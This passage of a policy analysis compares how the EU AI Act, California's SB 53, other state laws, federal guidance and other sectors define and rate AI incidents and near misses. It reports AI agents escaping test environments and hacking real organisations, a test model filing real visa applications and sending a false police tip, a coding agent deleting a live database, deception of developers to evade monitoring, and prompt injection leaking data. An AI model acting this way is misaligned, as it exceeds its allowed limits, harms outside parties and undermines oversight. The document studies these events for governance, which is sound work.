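Many countries can't yet classify incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points for the Act, and three more notifications were awaiting a final national decision. Once authorities are in place, the Commission will receive a report of every incident they classify as serious and can compare them. It will receive much less information about events that one authority considered serious and another did not, because the second authority will have nothing to send.

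### Whether the wording should be broad

The European Commission gives four aims for the reporting duty: early warning of harmful patterns, accountability for providers, quick corrective action and public trust. A broad definition serves early warning best, since nobody can list in advance every way a hiring program or triage tool might fail. When it opened the consultation with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission also said it wants to align with the OECD's framework. The Commission's "large scale" condition moves the Act closer to the OECD's definition, which requires a serious breach of rights.

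Companies object that they can't build a compliance process around unclear terms. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many of the terms as undefined or vague and reports broad criticism from industry. Soon after the European Parliament voted on the Act, the academic paper *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* also asked how anyone can assess the threshold uniformly when the whole reporting process depends on it. Mengesha and colleagues instead argue that the definition is too narrow.

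The companies' case is stronger on rights and infrastructure, where the draft is hard to reconcile with the Act or with other parts of the draft. Their case is weaker on health, because medical device makers have worked with similar criteria for years. DORA shows that numerical thresholds are possible, but an outage can be measured by its duration and the number of customers affected, while discrimination has no obvious unit. Requiring every authority to count victims across the whole EU would still remove one source of disagreement, and the Commission could add that rule to the final guidance in a sentence.

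Article 73 requires a report only after an injury, which is a more basic problem for the early-warning aim and one that clearer wording wouldn't solve. Thirty-eight corrected errors in six weeks are a better early warning, because they show the fault before anyone is hurt.

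## Deciding whether an incident is reportable under United States and other rules

Under the EU AI Act, whether a provider must report an injury depends largely on what its system is for. Whether the American state laws on AI incidents apply depends on how much computing power went into a model. These laws bind only the few companies that build the largest models, and legislators wrote them mostly with disasters in mind.

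### California's "critical safety incident"

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They must report any "critical safety incident" involving such a model. The term covers four events:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, changes them or takes a copy, and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
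- Loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't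 count as property damage.

The thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion matter less than they seem to. A developer has to report stolen weights or a loss of control that leads to even a single broken wrist, and deception can be reportable without any injury. Only the clause on a catastrophic risk that materialises depends directly on the number of victims, and its wording is unclear. Suppose somebody sets an unsupervised AI agent to attack a water company, and 30 people fall seriously ill. On a strict reading, the catastrophic risk has not materialised because there are too few victims. On a looser reading, any harm from the attack counts because the attack carried a risk of more than 50 victims and took place.

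The statute doesn't define "loss of control" or specify how much extra risk is "material", so two developers could disagree about whether identical events are reportable without either being obviously wrong.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only once it leads to an injury. A company that learned of the theft on day 1 and of the first victim on day 200 could arguably meet the deadline by reporting on day 215.

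Members of the public may also report incidents. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face a civil penalty for failing to report, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the Office must produce an anonymised summary every year. The state must also review each year whether its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer are still suitable, but this review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

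The same act has a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident" for its whistleblower protections. It covers general-purpose models of any size and includes theft of model weights that causes only property loss. An event can therefore count as a critical safety incident when deciding which employees the law protects, but not when deciding what their employer must report.

### New York and Illinois

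New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both laws shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially California's definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), published by the think tank CEPA. Sidhu and colleagues report that an earlier version of New York's law tied reportable incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or $1 billion in damage. Under that version, a disaster with 70 victims would have fallen short of New York's casualty threshold while meeting California's.

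A shared definition removes that mismatch, but three state authorities will still interpret it separately. The deadlines also differ. A developer covered by all three laws that discovers an incident on a Monday morning must report it by Thursday in New York and Illinois, but has until the Tuesday of the week after next in California. The early reports will contain less information, so a comparison between states would have to use the latest version of each report.

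These deadlines run from discovery, so they give a company no incentive to detect an incident sooner. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. Most of the delay came before detection, when none of the three laws' deadlines would have been running.

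The more basic obstacle is that few events qualify. In 2026, AI agents from several companies escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Fischer and Presta conclude that none of these breakouts has clearly met the state definition. They report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. A 72-hour deadline would probably not have changed that, because there was no injury to trigger the deadline.

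Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, also object to the scope of New York's law. They argue that a threshold based on computing power can't capture the risk of agents, which depends on how independently they act, what tools they have and where people use them. It also misses smaller models that anyone can download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Once a model is running on other people's machines, its developer can't see what happens, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, including to deployers such as hospitals, which the state laws leave out.

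### The hospital case under the state laws

The hospital's triage tool falls outside all three laws at the first step. Training software to rank patients from past records takes far fewer than 10^26 operations, so the tool's provider isn't a frontier developer.

If the provider had built the tool on one of the largest general-purpose models, however, the duty to report would fall on that model's developer, which might never hear about the injury. Even if it did, the case would involve a bodily injury but no stolen weights or deception. It would also be hard to describe as a loss of control, because the tool was doing the task the hospital installed it for, although it did so badly.

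Even if 60 patients had died, which is above California's threshold, this would not be a critical safety incident, because ranking patients wrongly isn't one of the three kinds of conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. An ordinary malfunction can therefore kill any number of people without becoming a critical safety incident. Once Article 73 of the AI Act applies in practice, the same provider would have to report even one lasting injury under that Act.

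### What the federal guidance calls a control incident

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts, according to Fischer and Presta. However, Hoefer writes that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force announced in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and then asked an official to design the process.

That same month, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA is responsible for the security of civilian networks and infrastructure. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) links the guidance to disclosures that summer by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that models had escaped from tests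 and hacked real organisations. The guidance uses the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, "super intelligence".

Its central term is the control incident, an event in which an AI agent does something significant and uninstructed that breaks the explicit or implicit limits its operator placed on the task, or the safeguards meant to keep humans in charge. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects anybody outside the company.

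The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The two can overlap, as when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. But an unauthorised payment by an agent could be a control incident without any break-in.

Hoefer considers one case that Anthropic disclosed a likely control incident, though not a conventional cyber intrusion. According to Hoefer, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

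The table compares it with the hospital case and the two events of 2025 that earlier showed how ratings depend on their purpose.

| Event | Critical safety incident in California? | Control incident under the federal guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's 40 wrong rankings | No | No, because the tool did its assigned task badly |
| A crafted email can make Copilot leak data | No | No, because the instruction comes from an attacker |
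| Replit's coding agent deletes a live database | No | Yes, if the accounts of it are accurate |
| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | No | Probably yes |

The guidance has no severity levels. NIST, NSA and CISA write that control incidents may vary in severity depending on what the agent did and how far it affected internal or external systems. They advise each organisation to set its own severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, and list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), outlines next steps that include revised guidelines for incident response, better collection of evidence and clearer responsibilities, but not a severity scale.

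Until such a scale exists, two laboratories could reasonably score the visa applications differently. One might score them low because the department processed none of them, while another might score them high because a model in a test acted on a live government website 20 times over about three months before anyone stopped it. "Significant" is also undefined, so a third laboratory might not record a control incident at all.

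SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's own reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least as strict. A developer that chose this route would break state law if it failed to follow the federal document. The October guidance looks like a poor candidate because its definition only partly overlaps with SB 53's. For example, a thief who steals model weights and uses them to injure somebody causes a critical safety incident under SB 53, but the federal definition would not cover it because no agent has acted without instructions.

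### Numerical thresholds for banks and networks

Other fields set much lower thresholds than California. For example, besides DORA's thresholds for customers and downtime, Gomez and colleagues list a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two member states and a financial impact above €100,000. A bank whose card payments fail for 26 hours in France and Belgium crosses the thresholds for duration and countries, so it has to report the incident even if only 2,000 of its million customers tried to pay. DORA's thresholds are based on effects, so a faulty AI fraud filter that blocked the payments would presumably count in the same way as a broken server.

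The Cyberspace Administration of China's reporting rules, in force since November 2025, grade cybersecurity incidents as (roughly translated) general, relatively major, major or particularly major. A personal data leak is relatively major if it affects at least 1 million people, major at 10 million and particularly major at 100 million. For direct economic losses, the thresholds are 5 million, 20 million and 100 million yuan. Operators must report incidents in the upper three grades, within one hour for critical infrastructure and four hours for most companies.

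The Chinese rules have no separate category for AI. They cover harm to networks, information systems and data, including harm from software faults as well as attacks. If an AI agent leaked the records of 2 million people, the incident would be graded "relatively major". An incident in which a chatbot encouraged a user to harm himself would not be covered, because no system or data was harmed. The hospital case has no obvious grade either, since the listed harms don't include an injury to one patient.

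| Rule | Financial threshold | What crossing it does |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | €100,000 | Counts as one of the two thresholds usually needed |
| China's cybersecurity rules | 5 million yuan, roughly $700,000 | Makes the incident reportable |
| California's SB 53 | $1 billion | Meets one part of the definition of catastrophic risk |

California's financial threshold is several thousand times DORA's, largely because DORA is for routine supervision of banks and SB 53 is for catastrophes. But an AI failure that costs a company $50 million would far exceed the financial thresholds in Europe and China, while in California the loss alone would not make it reportable.

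### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues built a framework for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, then applied it to ten documented incidents to find out which escalation rules would work on real cases.

The framework has eight criteria. The rater first checks whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event is in scope. Some events go straight to escalation even without harm: help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. For the rest, the rater looks for earlier incidents with the same root cause and assesses any as a group. The rater then identifies the kind of harm and checks whether it reaches level 4 out of 5. The remaining criteria are whether several countries must act to contain the incident, whether permanent damage in one country affects others, and whether a near miss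 has exposed a weakness that exists elsewhere.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | Hackers backed by a state using Claude Code for espionage; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm from chatbots; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian-linked websites that planted disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert, meaning that countries should share information or offer support (2) | An exposed database on the agent platform Moltbook; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer for rejecting its work |
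| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed role for AI; reported Israeli use of AI to choose military targets; OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The results look sensible, but they are weak evidence that the framework works. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and it acknowledges that other assessors might make some of the judgement calls differently. Two of the escalations are also questionable. The chatbot cases and the Grok images each scored 3 in several harm categories but 4 in none, and the scale has no rule for combining categories. The team escalated both after grouping the many small harms and rating their combined severity, but a rater who kept strictly to the scale could have stopped at 3.

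Gomez and colleagues analysed the AI Act and SB 53 as they stood in April 2026 and attributed missed incidents to four design patterns. They did not apply either law to the ten incidents.

Both laws usually require harm before a report is due. A developer may know that its model's weights were stolen but be unable to see what the thief does with them, so it doesn't know whether it has to report. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox. On SB 53, they quote the whistleblower definition, which includes weight theft that causes property loss. The definition for company reports requires death or bodily injury, so companies have to report fewer thefts than the paper suggests.

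**Assessing each incident alone.** SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no counterpart to DORA's rule for adding up related failures.

The third pattern is a threshold that nobody can test in practice. To apply the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would need to identify every relevant EU law, decide what infringes it, and find signs of infringement in its own data. SB 53 is precise enough to test, but its precise thresholds exclude incidents of moderate severity. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm but comes nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion.

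Finally, all the laws are written for harm that comes as separate events. Emotional dependence on chatbots has no clear start or end, and it occurs in several countries every day, so a rule that required a report whenever it existed would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers agree on harm categories, monitor them continuously, and report when a rate rises unusually far above normal, much as banks do with fraud losses. They concede that there is too little data yet to know what is normal.

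### Numbers or open wording

The best argument for numerical thresholds is that two people with the same facts will get the same answer. This holds for deaths, money, hours and customers, which a third party can count, and it holds even when the threshold is very low. The AI Act's "death of a person" is in effect a threshold of one, and it causes little dispute. Most of the dispute is about "serious" harm to health, for which the Act gives no number or list of injuries.

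A numerical threshold is useful only if the developer knows the count by the reporting deadline. Three days after an attack, a developer may not know whether 5 people are ill or 500. DORA addresses this by accepting estimates and later corrections, and SB 53 allows amended reports. A single high threshold can also treat nearly identical incidents differently, so that one with 51 serious injuries is reportable and one with 50 is not. And it gives companies a reason to describe one bad episode as several smaller ones.

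Open wording avoids these problems and can cover harms that nobody foresaw. But companies and authorities each interpret it in their own way, as European authorities could with "large scale". SB 53 has this problem even though it includes numerical thresholds. Deception is the only one of its four reportable events that doesn't require harm, and it counts only if someone judges that risk has "materially increased".

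DORA's approach seems the better model for countable harm, because a moderate failure can qualify on several grounds and none of the thresholds is very high. For weight theft and loss of control, a list of events that companies must always report would be easier to apply than a casualty figure or a phrase about risk, but it would also produce many more reports. CyberScoop notes that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened in the summer of 2026. An authority that received reports of them all would need to decide which to read first, and under the federal guidance each company would have scored the severity of its own incidents.

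## Including and rating near misses

When an AI agent breaks out of its test environment but damages nothing, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have caused harm but didn't, because of chance or because someone or something stopped it. A severity scheme can leave near misses out, list them separately, or rate them by the harm that could have followed. In the hospital case, nurses corrected 38 of the triage tool's 40 wrong rankings, one patient waited too long but was lucky, and one suffered a lasting injury. On the imaginary five-level scale where that injury is a 4, the record looks like this:

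| Treatment of near misses | The hospital's record | Scheme that works this way |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | One injury at level 4 | Article 73 of the EU AI Act |
| List them separately | One injury at level 4, and 39 near misses | OECD definitions, which call them hazards |
| Rate them by possible harm | 40 events, as many as all 40 at level 4 | CSET's 2021 scale, which covers harm that "nearly" occurred |

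Suppose the tool makes 80 wrong rankings in the next six weeks and the nurses catch every one. A record without near misses improves from one injury to none, although the tool has made twice as many errors. A record that rates possible harm gets worse, from up to 40 grave events to up to 80, but it doesn't distinguish a period in which a patient was hurt from one in which nobody was. Listing near misses separately shows both that injuries fell and that errors doubled. The hospital can also calculate that the nurses caught 95% of the errors in the first period and all of them in the second.

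A separate list of near misses is more useful if it includes what prevented the harm. Nurses prevented it in 38 of the 39 near misses, but no check worked in the other. That patient waited just as the injured patient did, and avoided harm only because of the course of the illness. A hospital that counts all 39 together could find the total reassuring, since a check worked in most of them.

### Rating by the worst plausible outcome

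One way to rate the severity of a near miss is to identify the worst credible outcome that could have happened if nothing had stopped it, and assign the level for that outcome. A rater can do this on the first day without knowing how the system works.

Deciding which outcomes are credible is difficult. If the tool ranked a patient as routine, the worst credible outcome is death for a patient with chest pain but an uncomfortable wait for one with a sprained ankle. The 38 corrected errors would therefore spread over most of the scale, and the rater would need to know each patient's symptoms to place them. The rater must also decide how many further failures to assume. Without the nurse's check, a doctor might still have noticed the patient with chest pain an hour later. If the rater assumes the doctor would have missed the patient too, a much larger share of the errors could end in death.

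Data on how often past errors caused harm could replace some of this guesswork, but the hospital has too little of it. Two errors got past the nurses, and one caused a lasting injury. The same rate among the 38 errors they caught would mean they prevented 19 lasting injuries. With only two cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1% to 99%, so they may have prevented anywhere from none to 37. The two cases are probably not typical either, since nurses are more likely to miss errors that are hard to see.

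A rater who has just read about a patient's permanent injury will also find it easier to imagine the same outcome for the other 39 patients than a rater who assessed them the week before.

### Rating by the safeguards that failed

The nuclear industry rates near misses largely by how much protection was left. It uses the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed in 1990. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) explains how to apply the scale.

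| Level | Name | What it covers, or an example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below scale | No safety significance |
| 1 | Anomaly | Weakened protection only |
| 2 | Incident | More seriously weakened protection, or minor actual consequences |
| 3 | Serious incident | The highest level for weakened protection alone |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
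| 6 | Serious accident | Worse consequences than level 5 |
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |

Each level of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below, whereas most AI scales don't define the distance between levels. Raters assess an event's harm to people and the environment, its damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, and its effect on "defence in depth" (the industry's term for having several layers of protection), then use the highest of the three ratings. A reactor core that melts inside an intact containment building releases almost no radioactive material, but it counts as damage to barriers, so it isn't subject to the level 3 limit on events that affect only defence in depth.

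The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale rates near misses in an area called defence in depth. Its designers included this area because most nuclear events are failures of equipment or procedure with no actual consequences, and a scale based on consequences alone would rate them all at 0.

The rater first identifies the worst accident the activity could cause if every safeguard failed, which limits how high a near miss can be rated. The limit is level 3 if that accident would be rated 5 or higher, level 2 if it would be rated 3 or 4, and level 1 if it would be rated 2 or lower. Within that limit, the rating depends on which safeguards still worked. For a running reactor, the rater also considers whether anything happened that required the safety systems to respond, and how common such events are. The rater can then add one level for a shared cause that could disable several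 safeguards at once, for poor procedures, or for a weak safety culture.

In one of the manual's worked examples, a fire in a turbine building cut off all the station's power. The operators shut the reactor down and kept it cool by pumping in water with diesel fire pumps, which are not normal safety equipment. Nobody was hurt, and the tables allowed a rating of 2 or 3. The manual rates the event 3 because no safety systems were available, many instrument readings were lost, and any one of several further failures could have caused an accident.

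In the other example, a voltage surge knocked out two of a plant's four backup power supplies. All the cooling systems were available, so the basic rating was 1. Investigators then found that the same surge could easily have disabled all four, which raised the rating to 2.

The IAEA's scale doesn't cover harm to patients from medical procedures, so the hospital can use only its method. A single wrong ranking can at worst kill one patient. If that death is rated 4, as one radiation death is, a near miss can be rated 2 at most. For the 38 corrected errors, the nurses' check worked and a doctor might have caught the error later, so the basic rating would be 0. A rater could raise it to 1 because the same fault continued for six weeks. For the patient who escaped harm by luck, every check failed, so the rating is 2. Two raters could test these judgements by finding out which checks took place,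 but no record would show how ill a patient might have become.

This method is harder to use on AI agents. A nuclear plant has documents listing its safety layers, and the amount of radioactive material on site limits the worst accident. A general-purpose agent with access to a company's network has no comparable limit, so the rater again has to set the ceiling by imagining worst cases. The layers may also be less independent than they look. If one language model monitors another and both misread the same kind of instruction, they are closer to one safeguard than two, as with the four power supplies.

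INES ratings are not perfectly consistent either. The IAEA warns against using them to compare the safety of countries, organisations or facilities, because countries report minor events differently and raters struggle to draw the line between levels 0 and 1 consistently. Events at level 2 or above are too few for meaningful comparisons. Ratings also depend on how events are grouped. Fukushima's rose from 5 to 7 after the authorities combined the events at three reactors into one. Even so, almost 80 countries have appointed officers to work with the scale, according to the IAEA, so many governments now describe events in the same terms.

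### What aviation adds

A method for rating near misses is of little use if nobody reports them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and healthcare. It describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975.

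The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, gave the job of running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to NASA, which has no power over them. NASA removes identifying details, and with certain exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone, so pilots can describe close calls candidly. Airlines must still report certain accidents and collisions to the regulator through a separate channel.

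*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, points to an EU aviation regulation that combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with compulsory removal of names. The regulation also includes "just culture", the principle that people shouldn't be punished for honest mistakes they report. The paper suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act.

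Copying ASRS has proved difficult. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a close-call system that NASA also runs, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical information, and their products cause harm in many industries at once. Labour unions help run some of aviation's other voluntary programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

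### The federal definition and GovAI's proposals

The October 2026 guidance on AI agents from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". An occurrence can therefore qualify if it nearly led to a loss of control, even if nobody would have been hurt.

This definition can classify an event differently from the ordinary one. When Anthropic's model filed 20 real visa applications, the State Department processed none of them, so in terms of harm the event looks like a near miss. Under the federal guidance it was probably a full control incident, because the model had already left its practice environment. It would have been a control near miss if a firewall had blocked the model before it reached the real website. The hospital's 38 corrected errors are neither control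 incidents nor control near misses, because the tool never went beyond its task.

An agent's attempt to get past a firewall is harder to classify. One company could argue that nothing happened because the firewall held. Another could argue that the attempt was an incident because it was a significant uninstructed action that broke an implicit rule. Their counts of near misses would then not be comparable.

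Three of the guidance's ten voluntary practices concern reporting. They cover working with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. Hoefer writes that the guidance creates channels for sharing information about both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance also asks companies to set up their own channels for outsiders to report control incidents to them. It does not require companies to use any of these channels.

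*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, proposes making reporting of near misses mandatory. Its main example is the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. California officials said the breach didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

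GovAI also wants the rules to cover events during training, evaluation and a company's internal use of its models. It asks for independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" incidents and near misses, better ways to trace an action to a particular agent, and rules on what data developers must keep. Developers would have to plan how to fix each failure, and someone would check that they had done so. To encourage early and candid reports, GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports.

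The proposal for investigations depends on a severity rating to determine which near misses are serious enough to investigate. How GovAI decides this would matter as much as the duty to report. A rule based on worst plausible outcomes could require an investigation of almost every escape by a capable agent, while one based on safeguards might require an investigation whenever at most one independent check was left.

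*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses how different jurisdictions govern advanced AI, and one of its criteria is whether reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks.

### Why include them

The most practical reason to include near misses is that they far outnumber harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If a fault produces 25 near misses a month and one injury for every 300 near misses, the first injury will come after about a year on average, while a list of near misses would reveal the fault within weeks.

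Near misses also show which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Hoefer adds that a collection of reports can help the government tell events that only look alarming in tests from those that tend to progress towards harm, a distinction that requires records of both.

Counting near misses also makes the assessment of the system fairer. The tool made the same kind of error with the patient who escaped harm as with the one who was injured. If only injuries count, the tool's rating depends on how ill the two patients happened to be. Including near misses makes the rating depend more on how the tool and the staff performed, which the hospital can change.

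### Objections and replies

How bad a near miss could have been is arguably a matter of opinion, so estimates of it should stay out of the main severity field. A database can record that no harm occurred, what prevented it and how many checks remained, and put any estimate of the worst outcome in a separate field with the rater's reasons. The count of actual harm then doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the worst outcome.

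The number of reports is a more serious problem, because the same 300 to 1 ratio that makes near misses informative could overwhelm the people reading the reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* mentions an AI agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. If every such purchase needed a report, reviewers would have little time for an agent that nearly got into a power company's network. One proposal in the article would make reporting mandatory for grave events, such as deaths, and voluntary for near misses. Wei and Heim find that most industries already divide their reporting roughly this way. Under INES, countries are asked to share events internationally if they rate 2 or above or attract international interest.

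Legal exposure gives companies a strong reason to stay silent because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report may show a plaintiff or prosecutor when the company found out about a failure and what its engineers knew. Several proposals try to reduce that risk or reward companies for taking it:

- *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators for companies that disclose near misses.
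- IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a think tank's proposal from 2024, sets out two routes. Developers who commit to reporting could pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. If reporting instead became part of a wider set of regulations, those could include safe harbours.
- Wei and Heim report a consensus in the research literature that people who report their own near misses shouldn't be punished, since no harm occurred.

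If the hospital's provider reported the 38 errors in week five and a patient was injured in week six, a broad safe harbour might deprive the patient of the best evidence that the provider knew about the errors. A narrower one would protect only the report and leave the underlying logs and emails available to a court. Wei and Heim also find that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because the two need opposite designs. They suggest that pursuing both could require separate systems.

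Confidential reports reach fewer readers, and removing details can make them less useful. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends replacing narrative text with broad categories that each contain enough reports to protect privacy. But Wei and Heim say that near-miss reports need extra information, such as how people and systems interacted, to be useful for learning. Readers may learn more from the nurse's description of how she spotted an error than from the category it falls into.

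Companies that choose what to disclose can distort any count of near misses. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google didn't tell the public for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If such a company reports five near misses in a year and a more open rival reports 200, the rival will look forty times as dangerous. Mandatory reporting reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because someone at the company still has to notice the event and decide it qualifies. Counts of near misses are therefore more reliable for tracking one organisation over time than for ranking several, and even then a rise may only mean that staff have become more willing to report.

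### Whether reporting near misses reduces accidents

There is fairly good evidence that near-miss reporting finds hazards. Wei and Heim report that the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) regularly produces warnings about hazards and has provided information that no other source did. Aviation has become much safer since 1975, but it is hard to tell how much ASRS contributed because aircraft, training, air traffic control and regulation also changed. The two million reports submitted to ASRS show that people use it, but not how many crashes it prevented.

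Wei and Heim cite a 1999 study by Jones, Kirchsteiger and Bjerke for the claim that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events. But reducing near misses isn't the same as reporting them. An organisation could collect reports and fix nothing, or fix a fault it found by other means.

The clearest figures in the review come from data breach reporting. When American states required companies to report breaches to their attorneys general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Complaints about breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed a loophole for encrypted data. These results support mandatory reporting of harmful events to officials who can take action, but they are weaker evidence for reporting near misses. Wei and Heim think the rules may have worked by deterring unsafe practices. A confidential, non-punitive system for near misses would have much less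 of this effect.

Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses, so there is little to measure yet. A trial of near-miss reporting would need many similar sites, because serious accidents are rare at any one site. Hospitals that use the same triage tool would be a good place to start. Half could begin reporting corrected errors to the provider immediately and the other half a year later, and researchers could compare how many patients in each group waited dangerously long.

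## Measuring whether raters agree

Comparing severity ratings between hospitals or databases works only if different raters would give the same event the same label. Inter-rater agreement measures how often they do. To test it, two or more people rate the same incidents without consulting each other, and someone compares their ratings. Few such tests have been published for AI incident schemes, and their figures are easy to misread.

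### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two raters read the same 100 incidents and label each one "serious" or "not serious".

| | Rater B: not serious | Rater B: serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: not serious | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Rater A: serious | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 incidents, which sounds excellent. But each of them uses "not serious" 94% of the time, so they would usually agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would choose "not serious" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36% of cases and "serious" in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%, which makes 88.72% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, probably the best-known agreement statistic, measures how far the raters got beyond that. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

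$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.8872}{1 - 0.8872} \approx 0.29$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. If the same raters had agreed on 46 serious and 46 other incidents and disagreed on the remaining 8, with each rater calling 4 of them serious, they would still have agreed on 92%, but kappa would be 0.84.

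Each rater reports 6 serious incidents, so two databases that published only their totals would appear to match. But the raters agree on only 2 of the 10 incidents that at least one of them called serious.

*The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* (McFadzean, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in real data. General practitioners (GPs) read prisoners' medical records to look for avoidable harm. Pairs of GPs agreed on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but kappa was only 0.12, because harm was rare and most of the agreement was on records where neither GP saw any. When the study team checked 335 of the GPs' judgements, it agreed with only 69%, but kappa was higher, at 0.37.

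Some statisticians consider kappa too harsh on rare categories. An alternative called Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is about 0.91 for the table above. Either the kappa of 0.29 or the AC1 of 0.91 would mislead readers on its own, so a database should publish the table as well.

### Scales with several levels

Cohen's kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense on a severity scale, where 1 against 2 is a quibble and 1 against 4 is a serious conflict. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two levels:

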